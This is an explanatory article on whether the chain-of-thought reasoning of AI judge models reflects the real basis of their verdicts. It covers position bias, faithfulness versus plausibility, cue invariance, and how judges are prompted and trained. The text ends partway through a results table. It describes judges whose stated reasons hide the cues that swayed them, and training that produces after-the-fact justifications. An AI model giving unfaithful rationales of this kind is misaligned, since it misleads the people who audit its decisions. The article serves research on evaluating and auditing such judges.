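# Chain-of-thought reasoning in AI judge models, and whether it shows the real basis of their verdicts

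## What is a judge model, and what would make its judgment faithful?

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores, ranks or classifies the output of another model or of a person. Its final output, the verdict, may be a score, a preference between two answers, or a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers turned to judges mostly because of cost. Human experts grade carefully, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, which is a poor measure of, for example, a story's quality. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges as an attempt to combine an expert's attention to context with the speed of an automatic measure.

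Most judge models now write out reasons along with their verdicts, and people tend to read those reasons as an account of how the judge reached its verdict. They are right to do so only if the reasons reflect how the judge actually reached it, and readers can't tell that from the text alone.

### What judges grade, and where

In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that tells the judge to write a step-by-step analysis, then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, though some prompts also allow a tie.

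Pointwise and pairwise judging each have drawbacks. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), a side-by-side comparison gives the judge a reference point for each answer, and its verdicts agree better with human ones. But sorting N answers by pairs takes on the order of N² comparisons, against N pointwise gradings, and pairwise judges are prone to position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions, then repeated the comparisons with the order swapped. GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt told it to ignore the order. When Vicuna-13B was compared with the clearly weaker Alpaca-13B instead, the verdicts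 conflicted on only 4.

Judge models are most familiar from benchmarks. In tests of software agents that operate a smartphone, for example, a judge decides whether the agent has completed its task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same kind of judge increasingly supplies the reward when developers train such agents. Safety testing relies on judges even more. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, call them "the primary way to evaluate safety at scale". The judge typically receives a user's request and a written policy, and labels the request safe or unsafe.

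A judge is called a reward model when its scores are used to train another model, and a generative reward model if it writes a rationale before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained chat models this way, using a judge that scored each answer from 0 to 9. A judge's mistakes can distort a ranking of models, and when the judge is used for training, they also affect what the other model learns.

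### How a judge arrives at a verdict

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the next step begins. *AdaptThink* (2025) gives the usual formula for a text y of m tokens written in response to a prompt x:

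$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already on the page. Each token depends on the prompt and on earlier tokens, never on later ones.

If the judge answers straight away, the verdict comes from a single distribution over next tokens. For a yes-or-no judge, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probability of every token that spells "yes" and divides it by the total for "yes" and "no" together. Results of 0.55 and 0.99 will usually print the same word, so the printed verdict doesn't show how strongly the judge favored it. Liu and colleagues keep this information by averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, so a judge that puts 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on a score of 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

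Things change when the judge writes a chain of thought, that is, reasoning text that comes before the verdict. (A reasoning model is a model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought, often in a separate block, before it answers.) Write x for the case, r for the reasoning and v for the verdict. Then:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)$$

The sum runs over every reasoning text the judge might have written, each weighted by how likely the judge was to write it. Each run produces only one r, so a reader sees just one of a very large number of possible texts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use the same sum for reasoning models in general, and point out that it differs from the probability the model gives an answer without thinking first. Asking a judge for reasons can therefore change its verdict as well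 as explain it.

The case x appears twice on the right-hand side, which creates a problem. Suppose a judge compares two essays, A and B, on whether a town should build a tram line, and it writes one of two texts, each half of the time. After a text that praises A's structure, A wins with probability 0.9. After a text that praises B's evidence, A wins with probability 0.1. Overall, A wins half of the time. Then someone adds a line to the prompt saying that a professor wrote essay A, and A's overall chance of winning rises to 0.7, though neither text mentions the professor.

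The label may act on the last step, p(v | x, r). The judge still writes each text half of the time, but A now wins with probability 0.95 after the praise of A and 0.45 after the praise of B, which averages to 0.7. A careful reader might notice this, because A often wins even after the judge has praised B. The label may instead act on the reasoning step, p(r | x). The judge now praises A 75% of the time, and each text leads to the same verdicts as before: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. No single output looks odd, because the label affects the verdict only by changing how often the judge writes each text.

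Formal work has paid more attention to whether the case influences the verdict directly, bypassing the written reasoning. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) call a decision process faithful if the input x influences the answer v only through the written reasoning r, so that p(v | x, r) = p(v | r). Ordinary models aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, because they still have access to the prompt when they write the answer. The condition is too weak to test whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict, because a judge can pass even when a label in the input determines which argument it writes. It is arguably also too strict, because a judge that goes back to the essays before deciding would fail.

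Reasoning is not necessarily faithful just because the verdict follows from it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), whose tasks include grading students' answers against a rubric, notes that a model can take a shortcut from the input and still reach the result that its intermediate steps imply. When the reasoning does determine the verdict, the judge decides before it writes the verdict token. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), in judges that write their reasoning before the verdict, the verdict token only transcribes a commitment already made in the prose. For these judges, the probability of the verdict given the input and the reasoning, p(v | x, r), is close to 0 or 1, so explaining the verdict requires explaining why the judge wrote that reasoning rather than some other.

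### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

A justification is explanatory text that a judge writes after its verdict. The word rationale covers both this and a chain of thought. The two can look identical on the page, but they stand in a different relation to the verdict. With a justification j, the order of writing gives

$$p(v, j \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\, p(j \mid x, v)$$

and j does not appear in the term that produces v. Delete the justification, or replace it with its opposite, and the verdict stays where it was. So the justification cannot have caused it. In their work on position bias, Wang and colleagues raised this against a popular prompt that asked for two scores on the first line and a "comprehensive explanation" underneath. They rewrote the prompt so that the explanation came first.

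A justification written after the verdict can still be true. A judge that picked an essay for its correct sums may well go on to write that the sums are correct. A chain of thought comes before the verdict, so it can be a cause of it, but the order alone doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose essay A gets the cost of the tram line wrong by a factor of ten and essay B gets it right. The teachers who marked the pair preferred B and gave A's mistake as their reason. Suppose also that the judge's only rule is to pick the essay that comes first in the prompt, whatever reasoning it writes.

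A verdict is accurate if it matches the reference, here the teachers' preference for B. A rationale agrees with human reasons if it gives the reasons the teachers gave, which researchers measure as rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that the judge also gives. A rationale is plausible if readers find it convincing, and it is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the verdict. The last two definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who took them from earlier work and asked researchers to stop running the two together. Any of the four can hold alone:

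| First in the prompt | Verdict | Stated reason | The only property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | "B has a shorter title." | Accuracy |
| A | A | "A's cost figure is ten times too high." | Agreement with human reasons |
| A | A | "A is better organised and argues more clearly." | Plausibility |
| A | A | "A came first." | Faithfulness |

The second rationale repeats the teachers' point but is unconvincing because it contradicts its own verdict. The third will satisfy readers who don't check the sums.

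The worrying case is a correct verdict with a convincing but unfaithful rationale. If B comes first, the judge may pick it and write that A's cost figure is ten times too high. The verdict is right, the teachers gave the same reason, and any reader would accept it. The rationale is still unfaithful, because the judge would pick A if the essays were swapped. Only swapping the essays reveals this, however closely one reads the rationale.

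Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Ratings by readers therefore measure plausibility, and comparison with human reference labels also pushes an evaluation toward measuring plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats agreement with human annotations as a stand-in for plausibility, though the second row of the table is a reason to keep the two apart. Sun considers how to measure faithfulness an open problem because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback, which rewards text that people like, could work against faithful explanations.

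Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is always faithful. Position bias shows why this makes sense. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's contradictions were concentrated among pairs with close scores. "B's sums are right" could therefore explain a judge's verdict well when one answer is much better, but poorly when the two are close.

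With real judges, this concern extends beyond position. Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy in the prompts of 13 judges and found that the judges mostly kept to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. If such a judge cites the policy as its reason, it may describe the policy correctly even though the policy did not cause its verdict.

### Cue invariance

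A direct test of faithfulness would have to identify which features of the case influenced the verdict and then check whether the rationale mentions them. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) takes roughly this view, expecting explanations to mention the concepts that directly influenced the answer. When the judge is evaluating an essay, the list of features to check has no obvious end. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, settle for a narrower test that an experimenter can control.

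They begin with a general condition, under which a rationale e is faithful if Pr(v | X, e) = Pr(v | X), where v is the verdict and X is the evidence in the texts. This means that once the evidence is known, the rationale adds no information about the verdict. They set the condition aside as too hard to verify, since nobody can observe or control everything in X. The condition would also wrongly reject a chain of thought that helps the judge reach its verdict. In the tram example, learning that the judge has praised A raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9.

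Their working definition is cue invariance. A cue, C, is information that should not affect the verdict, such as a label naming the author. A judge is cue-invariant if, with the texts held fixed, changing the cue changes neither the verdicts nor the rationales:

$$\Pr(v \mid X, C) = \Pr(v \mid X)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

The first equation means that each verdict is as likely with the cue as without it. In the second, φ(e) is a measurable property of the rationale, such as how often it calls an essay "authoritative", and its average must also stay the same. The professor label breaks the first equation when it raises A's chance of being chosen from 0.5 to 0.7. It would break the second if the judge chose A just as often but began to praise A's authority. Tapwal and colleagues test for both effects by hiding, showing and inverting labels on fixed texts.

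They describe cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, the judge that always picks the first essay and praises its organisation ignores the professor label completely. It therefore satisfies both equations when the order of the essays is held fixed, even though every reason it gives is false.

The condition is necessary if a reliable judge is one whose verdicts and reasons both rest on the evidence alone, but it is not necessary for faithfulness in the plain sense. A judge could be swayed by the label and write that it gave weight to the author being a professor. That rationale would be faithful, yet the judge would fail the first equation, and acknowledging the label's influence would make it fail the second. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) therefore separately measures verdict shift (the change in a judge's verdicts when only the cue changes)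 and cue acknowledgment (a mention of the cue in the rationale).

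## How are judges prompted to reason before they decide?

A rationale can influence a verdict only if the judge writes it first, and in an ordinary language model the prompt largely determines which comes first. Developers have asked judges for reasons since at least 2022, but not always before the verdict, even when they call the result a chain of thought.

### Explain, then decide

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published some of the best-known judge prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. The default prompt for comparing two answers gives the judge these instructions:

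1. Act as an impartial judge and choose the answer that serves the user better.
2. Consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail.
3. Begin by comparing the two answers and "provide a short explanation".
4. Ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.
5. After the explanation, print A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets, where a program can find it.

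The pointwise version has the same structure but ends in a rating from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues listed explanations as a main benefit of judge models because they make the outputs "interpretable". Their evidence for this concerned how plausible the judgments seemed to people. Those who had disagreed with GPT-4 called its judgments reasonable in 75% of cases after reading them.

The default prompt worked badly for mathematics. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own, but as a judge it declared the second assistant correct, then added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. The prompt had asked for an explanation first, but GPT-4 opened its explanation with the verdict, so this instruction doesn't guarantee that a judge will work out the answer before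 deciding.

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the chain-of-thought prompt, they instructed the judge to solve the question independently, step by step, then compare both answers with its own. For the reference-guided prompt, they had the judge solve the question in a separate run, then included its solution as a reference answer. They tested each prompt on ten mathematics questions, with the two answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments per prompt. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments with the default prompt, 6 with the chain-of-thought prompt and 3 with the reference-guided prompt.

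A gap of three judgments is small, but there is a good reason to expect it. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the judge sees the assistants' answers before it starts solving the problem, and GPT-4 often repeated their exact mistakes. In a separate run, the judge solves the problem without seeing those answers.

Later prompts have kept much of this design. *JudgeBench* (2024) compares models as judges using the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own reference answer, analyse both responses and then decide. *PopAlign* (2024) prints a similar prompt that ends in a five-level verdict, from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. That judge can see the candidates' answers when it writes its reference answer, so it runs the same risk of copying their mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) still uses the plain version in its main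 experiments, where judges write a detailed explanation before the verdict.

### Evaluation steps and rubrics

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, used the term "chain of thought" for a general list of grading steps, rather than for reasoning about a particular text. To grade the coherence of news summaries, they gave a model the task and a definition of coherence, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:". The model wrote three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The researchers then put these same steps in the prompt for every summary, above a form marked "scores ONLY".

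The model therefore wrote its chain of thought once per criterion, before seeing any summaries, and gave no reasons for individual scores. The steps may influence every score, but they can't explain why one summary got a 2 and another a 4. In the prompt for grading how engaging a chatbot's reply is, the last step is to briefly explain the rating, but the form below it has room only for a score.

To get finer grades than whole numbers, G-Eval takes the probability-weighted average of the possible scores. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled each score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.514 when the prompt included the steps and 0.500 when it did not. Chiang and Lee (2023) repeated the comparison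 with ChatGPT in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The steps helped with coherence, consistency and relevance but hurt with fluency. They were not surprised by the mixed result, because the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

A rubric lists the criteria and often describes what each score means. In one of the prompts that Chiang and Lee print, a reply gets 1 for naturalness if it is unnatural, 2 if it is strange but not entirely unnatural, and 3 if it is natural. Rubrics are still used, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists Prometheus and Auto-J among the judges that work from explicit ones. Other designs adapt the criteria. According to *HPSS* (2025), HD-Eval splits broad criteria into a hierarchy of narrower ones, while LLMBar tests metrics specific to each sample. Such metrics again tailor the evaluation to the individual case, which G-Eval's fixed steps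 do not.

Tapwal and colleagues go further with a staged procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes a passage to support each note. It may not give a verdict yet. The procedure then locks the notes, and the judge uses them alone to assign scores from 0 to 5. The verdict comes from each summary's weighted total:

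$$\text{total}(s) = \sum_{c} w_c \cdot \text{score}_c(s)$$

Here $c$ runs over the four criteria and $w_c$ is the weight of each, equal by default. This makes it clearer how the written reasons lead to the verdict than a free-form explanation does. The reasons may still be incomplete, however, because the printed prompt shows the judge each summary's label while it writes the notes, and a label could affect which strengths and weaknesses it writes down.

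### Rating before or after the explanation

Chiang and Lee also tested whether the order of rating and explanation matters. ChatGPT rated the 1,600 summaries in SummEval under four prompts that differed only in their last lines. "Score only" allowed nothing but a number. "Free text" asked an open question, such as how coherent the summary was on a scale of 1 to 5. "Rate-explain" asked for a line beginning "Rating:" and then one beginning "Rationale:", while "analyze-rate" asked for a concise analysis and then the rating. For each prompt, Chiang and Lee averaged 20 sampled ratings and calculated their Pearson correlation with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear match:

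| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 |
| Rate-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 |
| Analyze-rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 |

Chiang and Lee found that analysing first gave the highest mean, but rating first came close, and neither was significantly better overall. About 85% of the improvement over "score only" remained when ChatGPT gave its rating before writing the explanation, so the explanation can't have improved that rating.

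Chiang and Lee suggest that when a model has to explain its rating, it leans toward ratings that are easy to explain, and that these tend to be closer to human ones. A simpler possibility is that the wording of the prompt itself changes the ratings. ChatGPT mostly answered the free-text prompt with a bare number, yet the mean correlation still rose by about half as much as it did with analysis first, so wording can evidently have an effect without any written reasoning. When asking for reasons improves a judge's agreement with people, the reasons may therefore not be the cause.

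Some evidence suggests that writing the analysis first affects the rating. G-Eval's released fluency prompt used a 1–3 scale and different criteria from those of the human raters. This mismatch significantly lowered the correlation with human ratings under "analyze-rate". Chiang and Lee think this is probably because ChatGPT follows the prompt's criteria closely when it analyses first. All of these results come from a single 2023 model.

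More recent work also finds that order matters, but reasoning first is not always better. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports that dialogue scores depend on the order of the output instructions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges that gave the verdict before the critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings. In seven of eight, their critiques also matched their verdicts better than the critiques of critique-first judges did. A judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it, which makes the second result less impressive.

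### Two output schemas

Many judges return their output in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read easily. Here is a judgment on the two tram essays with the reason first:

```json
{"reason": "Essay A's cost figure is ten times too high.", "verdict": "B"}
```

And with the verdict first:

```json
{"verdict": "B", "reason": "Essay A's cost figure is ten times too high."}
```

A prompt can ask the judge to write its reason before its verdict or after it. A program extracts the same two fields in either case. But because the model writes from left to right, the reason is a chain of thought if it comes before the verdict and a justification if it comes after.

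Researchers sometimes call the output of the second schema a chain of thought. *The Judge Who Never Admits* tests whether "the judge's chain of thought" mentions the cue that changed the verdict. However, its printed prompt puts the number of the selected response before a brief explanation of "why this response is better", and forbids any commentary outside the JSON. Tapwal and colleagues describe one of their protocols as a structured chain of thought, with notes and scores on each criterion before the verdict. The printed prompt names the four criteria but has no field for notes or scores, and it puts "verdict" before "explanation". Apart from the criteria, it is nearly identical to their baseline prompt.

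A justification written after the verdict misleads the reader if it leaves out the label that swayed the judge. But it isn't evidence about what the judge would have written if it had reasoned first.

Some prompts explicitly ask for the verdict before the explanation. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) uses the scores-first layout that Wang and colleagues had criticised a year earlier. Its prompt attaches the instruction to avoid bias to the explanation, which the judge writes after giving the scores.

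Judges don't always open with a verdict as developers expect, so reading the verdict from the first token to save time can give the wrong result. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was under 3%. On the 924 pairs where a judge had not yet committed to an answer, forcing a verdict from the first token mostly picked whichever answer came first. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish writing. In up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge opened with one answer's letter and then reasoned its way to the other.

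### Extreme probabilities in Constitutional AI

Before most of these prompts existed, researchers at the AI company Anthropic noticed a side effect of having a judge reason first. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), they used a judge, which they called a feedback model, to decide which of two responses was less harmful. The prompt contained a conversation, a written principle and the two responses, marked A and B, and ended with "The answer is:". The probabilities the judge gave A and B became the training labels for a reward model. These labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning the judge's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

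The researchers then tried a version that began with "Let's think step-by-step" and included several handwritten examples of reasoning. The chain of thought usually stated which response was better, so the probability of the final letter was close to 0 or 1. The labels were no longer well calibrated, and models trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly. A range of 40% to 60% helped more, and the researchers used it for their main results.

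If a feedback model argues for response A in 60% of its runs, A's average probability over many runs will be about 0.6. But any single run will give a figure near 1 or 0 because, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* puts it, the judge has committed to one reasoning trace. The researchers noted that they would have needed several chains of thought per label to recover the average. Clamping, which turns 0.99 into 0.60 and 0.01 into 0.40, takes less compute but is cruder, because most labels then record which response won but almost nothing about how close the decision was.

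### When the judge is a reasoning model

With a reasoning model, the order of the fields matters less, because the chain of thought, r, usually comes before all of the output that the prompt asks for. If that output has the verdict v first and a justification j second, then

$$p(r, v, j \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r)\, p(j \mid x, r, v)$$

When a judge has a separate reasoning block, it can reason before giving its verdict even if the schema puts the verdict first. The justification that follows the verdict can't have caused it, but can draw on the earlier reasoning. Putting the "reason" field first doesn't restore the older arrangement, in which the judge did its reasoning in that field. The judge may have already settled on its verdict in the reasoning block, in which case the field holds a shorter second rationale, written for the reader after the decision.

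A judge's reasoning block and the "reason" field in its JSON output can give different rationales. For example, the judge might write in the block that a professor's essay is probably the better one, then fill in the field with praise for the essay's organisation. An auditor who read only the JSON would wrongly conclude that the judge never mentioned the professor label.

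## How are judges trained to reason?

A prompt can make a judge write its reasons before its verdict, but the underlying model limits how good those reasons are. Since early 2025, several research groups have therefore trained judges to reason. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is a lack of full evaluations written by people to train on. Correct verdicts are much easier to obtain, so most groups check only the judge's verdict, and the judge learns through training to produce reasoning that leads to a correct one.

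### Judging as a task with a checkable answer

The common recipe goes like this:

1. Collect pairs of answers where the developers already know which one is better.
2. Have the judge write several reasoning traces for each pair. (A trace is one complete chain of thought together with its verdict.)
3. Make the traces that end in the right verdict more likely, and the others less likely.

The labels can come from people, from a stronger model, or from the way the pair was made. Saha and colleagues used the last method to get about 22,000 labelled pairs without any human annotation. For most of these, a model answered both a real user's request and a slightly altered version of it. If the user wanted an essay about a tram line, for example, the altered request might ask about a bus route. The answer to the original request is labelled as the better one. The remaining pairs are solutions to mathematics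 problems, one that reaches the correct final answer and one that doesn't.

This gives even an open-ended request a "right" verdict that a program can check. But the label for a chat pair is still a guess about quality, since the answer to the altered request could occasionally be better.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The third step needs a rule for how much to reinforce each trace. Most of the judges described here use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* to train a model on mathematics. Reinforcement learning works better when it compares each reward with a baseline, meaning roughly what the model could have expected to earn on that case. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the baseline. GRPO does without the critic. It samples a group of traces for the same case and uses the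 group's average reward instead. If trace i earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of traces in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version with an outcome reward, a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference: 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

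Suppose a judge writes four traces about the two tram essays, and the reference label is B:

| Trace | Stated reason | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A's cost figure is ten times too high." | B | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "B has a shorter title." | B | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | "A is better organised." | A | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | "A's cost figure is ten times too high." | A | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a correct trace gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. Training raises the probability of the tokens in traces 1 and 2 and lowers it for those in traces 3 and 4. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so the remark about the title gets as much credit as the check on the cost figure. Training also penalises the reasoning in trace 4 along with its verdict, even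 though that reasoning identified the real mistake.

The advantages also depend on how often the judge gets the case right. If three of the four traces had been correct, each would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the judge would have learned nothing from the case. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, such as the judge before this stage of training.

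### A plan before the evaluation

Saha and colleagues at Meta trained their judge, EvalPlanner (January 2025), before GRPO became the usual choice for training judges. EvalPlanner divides the chain of thought into an evaluation plan and its execution. In one example, a user wants a restaurant's name and type extracted from a description. The judge plans to check that both attributes are there, that their values are right, and that nothing else has been added. It then works through these checks, finds that answer A also lists the location and price range, and picks B.

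Write q for the user's request, a and b for the answers, z for the plan and e for its execution. Saha and colleagues describe the verdict as

$$p(v \mid q, a, b) = \sum_{z} \sum_{e} p(z \mid q)\, p(e \mid z, q, a, b)\, p(v \mid e, z, q, a, b)$$

When the researchers made the training data, the plans depended only on the request, because the model that wrote them hadn't seen the answers. But the finished judge receives a prompt that contains both answers, and then writes the plan, the execution and the verdict in one go. The order of the answers or a label on one of them could therefore influence its choice of criteria, and only its training stops it from fitting the plan to the answer it prefers.

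For each request, the researchers sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, four for each order of the answers. They first fine-tuned the model on chains that had reached the right verdict. Then they ran two rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. In each pair, the preferred chain had reached the right verdict and the rejected chain the wrong one. EvalPlanner therefore has the same criterion as the recipe above, although it uses no numerical reward.

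In the DPO pairs as Saha and colleagues define them, the preferred and rejected chains share the same plan. The plan's probability cancels out of the comparison, so this step can only teach the judge to carry out a plan, although Saha and colleagues say it improves both the plans and their execution.

### Rewards for scores and for consistency

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, used reinforcement learning alone, without any example traces. Their judge reads two answers, reasons, and scores each from 1 to 10. The training data are about 100,000 comparisons with scores from GPT-4, and the reward has four parts:

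- **Format:** 1 if the reasoning and scores are inside the right tags, with deductions for errors.
- **Order:** 2 if the judge ranks the answers as GPT-4 did, and −1.5 if it doesn't.
- **Closeness:** 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by no more than 2 points in total.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as large as GPT-4's.

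If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5, a well-formatted trace would earn:

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The judge gets a slightly higher reward for exaggerating a difference than for understating it by the same amount. It also gets a higher reward for agreeing with GPT-4 than for disagreeing, even when GPT-4 is wrong, so it may learn some of GPT-4's biases along with its good judgment.

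In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) went back to a simpler reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. They used EvalPlanner's synthetic pairs but trained with GRPO, sampling five traces per prompt. To reduce position bias, they put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. They also tried a stricter reward that required a correct verdict in both orders.

The stricter reward was tested on the 8-billion-parameter J1 model, using the part of the PPE benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Swapping the answers flipped the verdict on 28.7% of pairs, down from 36.8%. The judge was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs, up from 39.1%, but its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. The 70-billion-parameter J1 model was trained on both orders without the stricter reward, and its verdicts flipped on 21.9% of pairs.

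Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version of the judge on the same pairs. It scores the two answers in separate runs, so their order can't affect the verdict. In training, it earned a reward if the better answer got the higher score. At 8 billion parameters, it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, compared with 43.9% for the pairwise judge.

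### Traces written with the answer in view

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce traces that the judge already sometimes writes. Many developers therefore first fine-tune the judge on example traces, and how they get those examples matters.

DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025) writes its own criteria for each case, called principles, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. In a pilot experiment, they found that GPT-4o's judgments didn't improve when it wrote its own principles. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions rose from 76.1% to 77.8%. This suggested that a judge could gain from learning to write better principles.

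The researchers built the example traces by sampling from existing models and discarding traces that gave a wrong answer the top score. They also dropped cases that a model got right every time. On some cases the models almost never reached the right verdict, so the researchers tried including the correct answer in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. With the hint, the models sometimes took shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving the hinted traces out of the fine-tuning lowered the judge's average score by 0.8 points, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the judge further with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

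*RM-R1* (May 2025) relies more heavily on hints. Chen, Li and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pair of answers along with the label, and asked it to justify the label. They then trained the judge to reproduce the justification followed by the label. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. About 8,700 of these traces were enough for this stage. They then trained the judge further with GRPO, again using rewards of 1 and −1.

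The stronger model writes this text with the verdict already fixed, so the text is a justification. The judge learns to write the same kind of text before its own verdict, where a reader will take it for a chain of thought. In the notation used earlier, the judge imitates p(r | x, v), reasoning written with the verdict given, when it has only x. It could do this by weighing the answers or by settling on a likely winner early and then arguing for it, and the distilled text would look much the same either way.

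RM-R1 also sorts each case into one of two types. If the question involves mathematics, code or multi-step inference, the judge solves it first and compares both answers with its own solution. For other questions, it writes a weighted rubric and explains the weights.

Distillation seems to have added less than reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Adding the rubrics and the sorting step raised it to 90.8%, and then adding distillation raised it to 91.4%.

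### How well the trained judges do

| System | Training data | What training favours | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | 22,000 synthetic pairs | Right verdict (DPO) | 93.9% on RewardBench, January 2025 |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4 | Format and agreement with GPT-4's scores | F1 of 75.05 on PandaLM, April 2025 |
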